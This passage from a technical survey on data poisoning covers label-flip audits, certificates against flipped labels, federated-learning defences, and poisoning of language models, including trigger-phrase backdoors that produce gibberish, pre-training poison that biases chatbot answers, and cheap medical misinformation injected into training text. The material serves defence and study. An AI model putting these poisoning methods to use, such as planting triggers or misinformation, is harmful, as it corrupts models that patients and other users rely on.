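This score would mislead the clinic, because a neighbour check works only where the wrong labels are a local minority. Suppose the nearest neighbours of a sepsis message are other sepsis messages, 40 in 50 of which are now labelled "routine". A flipped message disagrees with about a fifth of its neighbours and scores about 0.2, while the ten correctly labelled messages score about 0.8. The clinic would delete those ten correct labels, which are the ones it most needs.

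The second statistic compares an example with the average of each class. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of the features of all examples labelled $c$, again scaled to length 1. This average is the class's prototype. If $s_c(i)$ stands for the product of $f_i$ and $\mu_c$, which measures how closely example $i$ resembles class $c$, the score is

$$p(i)=\max_c s_c(i)-s_{\tilde y_i}(i)$$

The score is zero if the example's own class fits it best. Otherwise it measures how much better another class fits. Suppose there are only two features, and the prototypes for cats and dogs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A picture at (0.6, 0.8) then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if its label is "cat", and 0 if its label is "dog".

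Wrong labels distort the prototypes too, but only slightly when the class is large. If 1,500 of the clinic's messages are labelled "routine", the 40 flipped ones barely move their average. As long as sepsis messages resemble other urgent messages more than routine ones, the prototype score can catch flips that the neighbour score misses. Dey and Islam also use a trimmed version, which estimates each class's prototype, drops the 20% of the class farthest from it, and then recomputes the prototype.

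The third choice is which examples to delete. A fixed threshold of 0.5 on the neighbour score removes every example whose label most of its neighbours contradict. Other rules delete a fixed number of examples, or a fixed share of each class. The rule can matter as much as the statistic. SPECTRE, a backdoor defence discussed again below, scores each class on its own scale, so its scores can't be compared across classes. In one test, deleting the 2,728 examples with the highest scores overall caught 23% of the flipped labels, while deleting the same number within the affected class caught 80%.

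### Confident learning and loss filtering

Two common methods use a model's predictions instead of distances. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others, so that no prediction comes from a model that has already fitted the label in question. They then compute a threshold for each class $j$, the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on the examples $X_j$ that carry that label:

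$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

An example labelled $i$ counts as a likely $j$ if its predicted probability of $j$ is at least $t_j$. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one. If the clinic's threshold for "urgent" is 0.7, for example, a message labelled "routine" with a predicted probability of 0.85 for "urgent" counts as a likely error. Separate thresholds help with rare classes, where models tend to be less confident.

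The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, as in the noise model of Angluin and Laird. A leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard is assumed to have the same chance of each error. The sepsis attacker violated this assumption by choosing which urgent messages to relabel based on their content. Cross-validation wouldn't fix this, because most sepsis labels in every part of the file are flipped, so models trained on those parts would also tend to predict "routine" for sepsis.

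Loss filtering takes less work. A model learns the right answers from the correct labels, so an example with a wrong label should have a higher loss. Developers keep the examples with small losses and distrust the rest. Li and Wang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Small-Loss* on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained on unlabelled pictures, and kept DINOv2 frozen. The losses of correctly and wrongly labelled pictures overlapped by 53% to 61%.

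With 40% of labels flipped at random, 95.2% of the pictures that the loss filter kept were correctly labelled. The figure fell to 82.2% when labels were flipped to similar-looking diagnoses instead. In both cases the filter kept only about 40% of the data.

Such a filter can also damage a model by itself. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which picks small-loss examples for the other. When Li and Wang changed 40% of labels to similar diagnoses, the model trained with Co-Teaching had an overall accuracy of 68% but never recognised three rare classes, one of them a skin cancer. Rare classes are probably harder to fit, so their examples have high losses whether or not the labels are right. If a hospital used such a filter against poisoning, its model could lose the same kind of ability that a targeted attacker would try to remove.

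### Why wrong labels disappear once a model has fitted them

Dey and Islam wanted to know whether the statistic or the feature space limits an audit. They used the FLIP attack on CIFAR-10, which plants a backdoor through 1,500 wrong labels, and compared the same audits in different feature spaces. When the attack aimed to turn dogs into cats, the neighbour score gave these results:

| Source of the features | AUROC |
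|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The first figure is close to guessing, and the prototype score did no better in that space, at 0.511. The last row isn't a usable defence, since a developer with correct labels doesn't need an audit, but it shows that training on labels doesn't in itself produce poor features for this purpose. If it did, the last row would be low too. The features are therefore poor because the network fitted the wrong labels.

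During training, the network adjusts its features until the labels fit. To fit 1,500 wrong "cat" labels, mostly on pictures of dogs, it has to move those pictures' features closer to those of cats. After training, their nearest neighbours are labelled "cat", so the neighbour score doesn't flag them. DINOv2 was trained without the labels, so the wrong ones didn't affect its features.

Ordinary labelling mistakes also become harder to detect as a model fits them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, of which 8.3% were wrong. They counted the examples whose label differed from those of most of their ten nearest neighbours. After two passes through the data, the count was 9.0%, close to the true rate, but after 40 passes it was 0.9%. Developers who must audit with their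 own model should therefore use an early checkpoint. However, the study involved no attacker, and a model might fit poisoned examples chosen for their influence sooner than it fits ordinary mistakes.

They also found that some evidence survives in the gradient, the adjustment that an example asks of the network. For an example with label $y$, it has the form

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(y)=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\varphi_y$$

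Here $p_y$ is the model's probability for the label, and $\varphi_y$ is that label's score minus a weighted average of the other labels' scores, with the weights held fixed. As the model fits the label, $1-p_y$ approaches zero and the gradient becomes tiny. Dividing the gradient by its size cancels that factor and leaves only the pattern of which parts of the network the example would change most. A picture of a dog labelled "cat" has a different pattern from pictures of real cats, and relabelling it "dog" makes its pattern resemble those of other dogs.

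On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, about 40% of which are wrong, this method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 after the model had fitted nearly all of them. The loss and two related scores reached 0.73 to 0.76. A fitted model still contains traces of its wrong labels, but common audits don't measure them. The method also misses many errors. When 8.3% of the labels were wrong, it flagged 4.5% of the examples, and the errors it missed were mostly between classes that are easy to confuse.

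### What protection costs

Before this work, the usual defences against poisoned data searched the features of the poisoned network. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and flags the examples that lie far along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures with estimates of the average and spread that a few poisoned examples can't easily distort. Jha and colleagues had recommended SPECTRE against their FLIP attack.

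Dey and Islam confirmed that SPECTRE stops the attack on truck-to-deer, then measured how much good data it destroys. The table shows how many correctly labelled images each method deleted to catch 90% of the 1,500 flips:

| Method | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototype, DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | not reached |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
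| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | not reached |
| Loss of the poisoned network | 14,382 | 29,393 |

"Not reached" means that the method caught less than 90% of the flips even after deleting half of every class. A defender could not stop at exactly 90%, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong. A defender could instead delete every image whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours, which caught 91.3% of the flips on truck-to-deer but 67.7% on dog-to-cat. SPECTRE also performs much better when given the class that contains the poison. On dog-to-cat, it then caught 82.8% of the flips while wrongly deleting 1,739 clean images, which is competitive with the prototype audit.

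Running the older methods on DINOv2 features doesn't help. On dog-to-cat, the AUROC of activation clustering within the class that received the flips fell from 0.903 on the poisoned network's features to 0.122 on the frozen DINOv2 features. Activation clustering looks for a separate group inside a class, and the poisoned network creates that group as it learns the backdoor. Frozen features do help statistics that compare an example with its label.

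Dey and Islam then retrained the network on the remaining data, with three runs for each entry:

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, trimmed prototype | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
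| Dog to cat, trimmed prototype | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the truck-to-deer backdoor and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The dog-to-cat attack still worked on about 25% of pictures after the audit, compared with the 6.1% of dogs that a clean network mistakes for cats.

The difference seems to come from how much the two classes resemble each other. Dey and Islam counted the pictures that an attacker could relabel without most of the neighbours disagreeing. They found 265 such dogs near the cats and no such trucks near the deer. Two other attacks, car-to-truck and cat-to-dog, had counts of 72 and 82, and the audit again left attack success at about 24%. The count seems to separate attacks the audit can remove from those it can only weaken, but it didn't predict how much of an attack would remain. Even that separation is tentative, because only one of the four tested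 pairs had a count of zero.

Running DINOv2 over the images took about 8% of the time needed to train the network once. SPECTRE roughly doubles the total time because it needs a fully trained network before scoring. But DINOv2 already separates the CIFAR-10 classes very well, and Dey and Islam warn that it may not do so for medical scans or satellite pictures. The skin-lesion results partly support this concern. Even with correct labels, a linear classifier on DINOv2 features recognised only 62% of cases, averaged over the eight diagnoses. In an audit of those images, neighbours would share a diagnosis far less consistently than neighbours in CIFAR-10 share a class.

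### Why a better detection score can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam ran five audits on the dog-to-cat flip, each using the same DINOv2 features and deleting 2,728 images. The table adds a second detection score, AUPRC, which is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 0.03, since 3% of the labels are wrong.

| Audit | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
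|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

Someone choosing by AUROC would pick one of the neighbour scores over the prototypes, even though the prototypes protect the model best. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a deletion rule uses only the top. For example, suppose two detectors are searching for 1,500 flipped labels among 48,500 correct ones. The first ranks 1,125 of the flips above everything else and each of the other 375 above 80% of the correct labels, for an AUROC of 0.95. The second ranks all the flips just below the most suspicious 4% of correct labels, for an AUROC of 0.96. If the developers delete the 1,500 top-ranked examples, the first detector removes 1,125 flips and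 the second removes none.

AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the list and comes closer to the right order, though it isn't perfect either. Neighbour similarity beat neighbour disagreement on both scores but left a slightly worse model. The gap is about three points, roughly what a different training run can produce, but neighbour similarity also left the worse model on truck-to-deer. Detection scores also count every flip equally, whereas a few well-chosen flips can cause most of the damage, so it matters which ones an audit misses. The reliable test is to retrain the model and measure it, which developers can do for clean accuracy but not for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

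All these figures are for an attacker who doesn't take the audit into account. An attacker who knows which audit the developers use can choose flips it tends to miss, and the audit that scored best was the easiest to evade this way.

### Ordinary annotation errors

A wrong label is weak evidence of an attack because datasets contain so many of them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten widely used datasets. Crowdworkers then checked flagged examples, five to each example. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with rates of 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 2.9% for IMDB reviews, 5.8% for ImageNet photographs and 10.1% for QuickDraw sketches. The crowdworkers confirmed errors in only 51% of the flagged examples they checked,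 and in only 15 of 100 for MNIST.

Some datasets have much higher error rates. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items examined in two collections that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Correcting the errors raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. The error rate also depends on how the labels are produced. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists error rates of 9% and 40% for two sets of human labels on the same CIFAR-10 pictures. The two sets combine the annotators' answers differently.

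The FLIP attack needs 3% wrong labels and the sepsis attack 2%, so either would fit well within these ranges. A concentration of errors in one place isn't clear evidence of an attack either, because honest errors also cluster. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that 10.5% of all labels in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, were wrong, but 31% were wrong in the category "letter", mostly through confusion with "memo". A targeted attack that flipped labels between these two categories would leave much the same pattern.

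The kinds of errors in a dataset are better evidence of label flipping than the number of errors. People confuse letters with memos, but rarely trucks with deer. Annotators also tend to err on ambiguous examples, whereas the flips that hurt support vector machines most were on clear ones. To check for an attack, new annotators can label the suspicious examples without seeing the old labels. If they make the same mistakes, the examples are probably hard. If they agree on a different answer, and most of the original labels came from one account or one afternoon, an attack becomes more plausible, though a single badly briefed annotator would produce the same pattern.

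Careless relabelling can introduce more errors than it fixes, according to *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025). The paper reports that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, were missing or inaccurate, and that its correction method left up to 66% of the errors undetected.

### Guarantees against a limited number of flips

Unlike an audit, a certificate gives assurance about flips that go undetected. For a particular input, it is a number $r$ such that changing any $r$ or fewer training labels can't change the model's answer. The guarantee also applies when the training file may already contain flips. If a clinic trains on such a file and an answer has a certificate of 40, correcting up to 40 labels would have left that answer the same.

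Partition voting is the easiest certificate to understand. The developers divide the training data into separate groups by a rule that ignores the labels, train one model on each group, and let the models vote. Each label belongs to one group, so one flip can change at most one vote. If 101 models vote 70 to 31, the lead is 39 votes, and each changed vote cuts it by two. If 19 flips each change a vote, the original answer still wins by 51 to 50, but a twentieth could reverse the result. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the certificate, which is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

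At least 91 of the 101 models would have to give the same answer for the vote to withstand the 40 flips in the sepsis attack. The clinic has only 50 sepsis messages, so at least 51 of the models would train without any. Those models might still classify sepsis correctly because it resembles other emergencies, or they might agree on the wrong answer. A certificate guarantees only that the flips can't change the answer, so the certified answer can still be wrong. Partition voting is weakest for rare cases because it spreads the few examples across many models.

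In randomized smoothing, developers in principle flip some labels at random, train a model and record its answer, then repeat this many times and use the most common answer. A few malicious flips can only slightly change how likely each randomly altered dataset is, so they can't overturn an answer that wins by a large enough margin. The method for label flips has relied on linear classifiers, which limits its use.

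Both methods can understate how robust a model is. Partition voting, for instance, assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) produced the first exact certificates for neural networks. They used the fact that an extremely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, gives the same answers as a support vector machine with a matching kernel. This equivalence turns the attacker's nested optimisation, which Xiao and colleagues could only approximate, into a single problem that software can solve exactly.

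The experiments were small. In one, a network classified research papers in a citation graph after training on 20 labels. On average, no single flip could change more than 13.6% of its test answers, so the certificate covered the other 86.4%. It covered 55.6% against two flips and 46.8% against three. These figures assume that the attacker chooses one set of flips for the whole test, as a real attacker must. Certifying each answer separately allows a different worst case for each one, so it covers far fewer answers. With 20% of labels flipped, it certified none, while the joint certificate still covered more than 40%.

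The computation grows exponentially with the number of labels in the worst case. Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed this obstacle for strongly regularised models and certified some CIFAR-10 test images against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training data. An earlier evaluation of partition voting had certified none beyond 500. They also found that splitting the data less can help: with exact information about each model, 10 groups gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups. These results hold exactly for infinitely wide networks but only approximately for real ones. FLIP works almost every time on an ordinary network with 1,000 flips, so certificates now cover as many flips as real attacks use, but only for a restricted kind of model and some of its answers.

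### When the server can't see the labels

In federated learning, clients such as hospitals or phones train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own examples and sends it to a server, which averages the copies and starts another round. No one at the server can audit the labels, so the defence has to identify dishonest clients.

One approach is to ask each client how well the shared model predicts its labels. A client that has flipped them should report low accuracy, but so may an honest client with many hard cases. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, correct for this. Each client reports how many examples of each class it has and how many the shared model gets right. The server pools the reports to estimate the accuracy $\hat A_k$ on each class $k$, then computes for client $j$

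$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k\pi_{jk}\hat A_k$$

where $a_j$ is the accuracy that the client reports and $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of its examples in class $k$. Suppose the model is 90% accurate on one class and 50% on another. A client with 80% of its data in the harder class should report 58%, so a report of 58% is no cause for suspicion. A report of 30% gives a residual of −0.28.

Since clients can send false information, the server also compares the change in each client's last layer with the typical change. It excludes up to 40% of the clients if they repeatedly trigger warnings.

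Rahman and colleagues tested AntiFLipper with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, eight of which swapped the labels of paired classes throughout their data. When the mix of classes differed moderately between clients, AntiFLipper excluded all eight attackers and no honest clients. Accuracy was 72.0%, against 44.2% for plain averaging and 69.2% for the best competing method, which needed 100 clean images at the server. In another test, there were no attackers and class mixes differed widely between clients. A version that did not correct clients' accuracy reports for class mix excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest clients on average, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. The full AntiFLipper excluded none, though its accuracy was about three points below that of plain averaging.

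The defence fails when the clients' data differ greatly and the attackers also falsify their reports. Under those conditions, it found 1 attacker in 24 over three runs and did no better than no defence. A few clients hold most of each class, so the attackers' own reports largely determine the standard the server checks them against. The check on the last layer doesn't help either, because honest clients' changes already differ greatly from one another.

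*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) uses the first rounds to learn what normal model changes look like, instead of relying on reports. The paper reports accuracy gains of 43% to 65% on the class under attack. The method assumes that no attacker takes part in those rounds, which a server has no obvious way to verify.

Excluding attackers can reduce accuracy when they flip fewer labels. When Rahman and colleagues had attackers flip only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper still found every attacker, but its model was 72.1% accurate, compared with 73.6% for plain averaging, because excluding a client also discards its correct labels. A hospital that flipped only its sepsis labels would shift its reported counts much less than flipping a quarter of all its labels would, and overall accuracy would give little reason to investigate.

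## Capability reduction: how poisoned data makes a model worse

The sepsis attack removes one ability and leaves the others alone. An attacker may instead want a model that is worse at everything, or one that works normally until a chosen phrase appears. To compare these aims, let $P$ be the poison, which must fit the attacker's budget, and let $L_S(P)$ be the model's average loss on a set of inputs $S$ after training on data that include $P$. The attacker then solves one of three problems:

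$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Broad:}\quad &\max_P\; L_{\text{all}}(P)\\
\text{Narrow:}\quad &\max_P\; L_{G}(P)-c\,L_{\text{rest}}(P)\\
\text{Triggered:}\quad &\max_P\; L_{\text{trigger}}(P)-c\,L_{\text{no trigger}}(P)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $G$ is either a group of inputs, such as sepsis messages, or a skill, such as arithmetic. The constant $c$ measures how much the attacker wants the model to behave normally outside $G$.

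### Worse at everything

Researchers call broad poisoning "indiscriminate". Random label flips, its crudest form, had little effect on the random forest in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed a stronger attack that adds new examples to the training set. As with the optimised flips against support vector machines, the attacker has to anticipate the model that training will produce. That is harder with a neural network, because testing each possible set of poisoned examples would take a new training run.

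The method estimates how the trained parameters would shift if the poisoned examples changed slightly. It also trains a second network to produce tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once, whereas many earlier methods built them one at a time. The attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure.

Even with these advantages, the damage was small. Adding 3% poisoned data lowered a small image network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11 points and a larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points. By comparison, the FLIP attack changed 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and planted a backdoor that worked almost every time.

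A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether the attacks were badly optimised or whether something prevents them from working. They compared poisoning with an attack that skips the data and edits the model's parameters directly. These are the accuracies on MNIST:

| Model | Clean | After 3% poisoned data | After direct editing |
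|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 89.56% | 69.80% |
| Simple neural network | 98.04% | 96.54% | 76.51% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 98.02% | 73.24% |

The direct edits could change the parameters by at most half their overall size. Poisoning changed them by more than that in all three cases but did much less harm. Very bad models therefore exist close to the good one, but training on a small amount of poisoned data doesn't reach them.

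The explanation is that training settles where the adjustments requested by the examples cancel out. Let $w$ be the parameters the attacker wants, $\bar g_{\text{clean}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{poison}}$ the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at $w$, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned examples per clean one. Training can settle at $w$ only if

$$\bar g_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\bar g_{\text{poison}}=0$$

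A bad model gets many clean examples wrong, so the clean data push hard against it. The poison has to push back equally hard, and for most classifiers there is a limit to how hard one example can push. In logistic regression, let $m$ be the margin by which the attacker's model gets an example right, negative if it gets it wrong. Measured along the direction of $w$, the example pushes in the attacker's favour by

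$$\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

This value never exceeds about 0.28. An example that the attacker's model already fits easily requires almost no adjustment, and one that it gets wrong requires an adjustment in the opposite direction.

Suppose the attacker wants a model that misclassifies 20% of clean examples, each with a margin of −2, and gets the rest right with a margin of 2. By the formula, the clean examples push against this model by 0.16 on average. Dividing by 0.28 gives 0.58, so the attacker needs at least 58 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, however they are designed. If the model misclassifies only 10% at the same margins, the clean examples favor it on balance and there is no threshold, although an attacker with few poisoned examples might need implausibly large inputs. Least-squares regression has no threshold for any target, because one sufficiently extreme example can outweigh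 any number of ordinary ones.

The threshold applies to one chosen set of parameters, so a different model that is nearly as bad may be easier to reach. Lu and colleagues used this to develop a stronger attack, Gradient Canceling, which starts from a damaging set of parameters and builds examples whose gradients cancel those of the clean data. It beat earlier indiscriminate attacks on several datasets and models. Their work also explains why an attacker who can add only a small share of poisoned data may be unable to wreck a classifier.

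### Worse on one group or one subject

Damaging a model's performance on one group takes fewer poisoned examples than damaging it overall. This is called subpopulation poisoning, and the sepsis attack is an example. The attacker defines the group by a recorded trait, such as patients over 80, or picks a cluster of similar inputs in feature space. The sepsis attacker needed to flip only a little over half of the group's labels. An attacker who can only add examples needs more mislabelled ones than the group has correct ones, which means over 50 for sepsis. Adding data from outside the group doesn't make either attack harder.

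Whether the damage stays inside the group depends partly on the model. A flexible model can learn an exception for sepsis, but a classifier restricted to a straight boundary may have to move the whole boundary. It would then also label messages about other serious infections "routine", which makes the attack easier to notice.

Subpopulation poisoning is so hard to defend against because poisoned data can look exactly like honest data. A file in which most sepsis messages are labelled "routine" could also come from an honest clinic where sepsis really was routine, and no algorithm can tell from the file alone which clinic produced it. The defender needs outside knowledge, such as a few labels from a trusted doctor.

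With language models, the equivalent of a group is often a subject or a single fact. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether false statements in pre-training text could change what a finished chatbot says. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned them on example conversations and with direct preference optimization (DPO). In one attack, 0.1% of the pre-training data consisted of invented conversations that always favoured one side of a comparison. Half the comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half were factual comparisons that the conversations always got wrong, for instance by saying that California is larger than Texas.

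After fine-tuning, the poisoned models preferred the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, even on questions worded differently from those in the poison. The attack used no trigger, so the bias affected everyone who asked. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss this kind of poison because it is ordinary English. They also think an attacker could realistically insert the amount of poisoned data they used. By one estimate, an attacker who times edits to coincide with Wikipedia's periodic copies could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the pre-training data for OLMo, the open model whose design they used.

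In a more worrying example from medicine, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The US health agency AHRQ summarises it in PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The researchers worked with The Pile, a public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, which appear in about 4.5% of its documents. They then had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields.

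Models trained on the altered text gave more false answers about the targeted field and produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the attack had not touched. When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of answers still contained false information. That figure means little without the rate for a clean model, since all language models make mistakes. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives a more useful comparison, reporting that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens raised harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

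Accounts of the study differ on which models the researchers attacked. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The passage that TechSpot quotes mentions LLaMA 2 only in an estimate that a similar attack on its largest version would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That estimate assumes that the required share of poisoned data stays constant as the training data grow. If the required number of poisoned documents stays constant instead, as it did for some backdoors, the attack would cost even less. Nobody seems to have established which applies to triggerless misinformation, which has to compete with true statements about the same subject.

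The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried, probably because such benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, few of which would concern the altered topics. Neither prompting the models differently nor training them further to follow instructions removed the misinformation.

As a defence, the researchers proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, but gives no false positive rate. The program works equally well on false claims that came from honest mistakes in the training data, but it depends on the graph being complete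 and up to date.

### Worse only after a trigger

The best-known recent experiment on damaging language models appears in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They wanted a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a phrase on a website to make a model unusable when it retrieves a page from the site. The attack is also easy to measure during pre-training, whereas testing for insecure code, for example, would first require fine-tuning the model to write programs.

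The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made up of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models.

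To detect gibberish, the researchers measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when each token is hard to predict from those before it. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

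The poisoned models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent, so this result does not show a general loss of ability. Souly and colleagues also ran standard tests of reading, reasoning and science knowledge on an existing model, Pythia, with a separate backdoor that made it switch from English to German. No score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. The figure of 250 therefore measures how much data it takes to teach a model one new response to one new phrase, not how much it takes to make the model worse at anything people normally use it for.

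In the Pythia experiments, packing more poisoned examples into each training batch raised the number needed to implant the backdoor, perhaps because the model then took fewer steps towards the new behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. In tests described in the appendix, the pre-training attacks did not survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Those tests used fairly small models and a simple form of fine-tuning, so they don't show what would happen to a commercial model.

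Zhang and colleagues also trained models to answer a trigger with gibberish, and this behavior survived both stages of fine-tuning. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, some of the finished chatbots produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was as fluent as that of clean models. The effect persisted when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

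That share is one million tokens out of 100 billion, more than twice as many as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain. The poison was also written as conversations between a user and an assistant, which is how people use the finished model. Either difference might explain why one attack lasted and the other didn't. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether the share of poisoned tokens or their number matters.

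Zhang and colleagues also tried to plant a trigger that would make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, but poisoning 0.1% of the data wasn't enough. The models' behaviour changed, but they often produced incoherent text because they had not learned to hold a conversation from the poisoned examples alone. Using a trigger to disrupt a model's output is apparently easier than using one to make the model produce something specific and useful to the attacker.

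Gibberish is also easier to find in the training data. A perplexity filter might remove documents full of random tokens, although developers don't apply every filter to every source. If the documents get through, ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor.

### Owners who spoil their own data

Some owners poison their data so that if a company copies it and trains on it without permission, the resulting model is worse. These defences are a form of capability reduction, and they give some of the best evidence about which abilities poisoned data can damage.

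Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, studied companies that sell access to a language model and want to stop customers from training a rival on its answers. One defence is to replace a share of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Jiang had Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 of other kinds) and made the wrong answers by asking the same model to reach an incorrect result. He then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the answers and tested it.

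| Answers replaced | Conversation, out of 10 | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.20 | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| 5% | 7.84 | 66.6% | 91.5% |
| 15% | 7.75 | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 7.63 | 66.6% | 93.9% |

Jiang concludes that this poison mainly harms conversation and leaves specific skills intact, but the code results only weakly support that. The test has 164 problems, so the apparent improvement at 30% amounts to four problems. More importantly, the copied model may have trained on mostly correct code. When Jiang tested the original model with 30% of its answers replaced, its code score fell by only about 1%, because many programs that were meant to fail still passed.

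The mathematics result is more informative because the replaced answers were actually wrong. They cut the original model's score from 78.4% to about 60%, but the copy lost only 1.2 points. The copy was already a capable model before this training, so it may have relied on what it knew and learned mainly style from the new answers. If so, the result is weak evidence about a model that has to learn mathematics from the poisoned data. The conversation scores also warrant some caution, because the model that judged them was the one Jiang had used as the starting point for the copy.

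As a defence, the poison therefore hurt paying customers more than the copier. Removing the reasoning from the answers cut the copy's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%, but the company's own service scored 12.6%. In this experiment, leaving out useful information damaged mathematical ability far more than adding false information did.

*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had more success with computer code. Its method, FunPoison, protects collections of programs that are public but not meant for training. An earlier method, CoProtector, broke the programs or scrambled their comments, and reduced a model's performance only when the owner altered the entire collection. FunPoison inserts short fragments of code that run but don't affect the result, so people can still use the programs. One large Java library still passed all 57,764 of its tests after the researchers altered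 191 of its 1,908 functions.

They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100,000 Java functions and measured how many programming tasks it solved at the first attempt:

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31% |
| Clean functions | 38% |
| 10% of functions contain fragments that run | 20% |
| 10% contain the same fragments in branches that never run | 38% |

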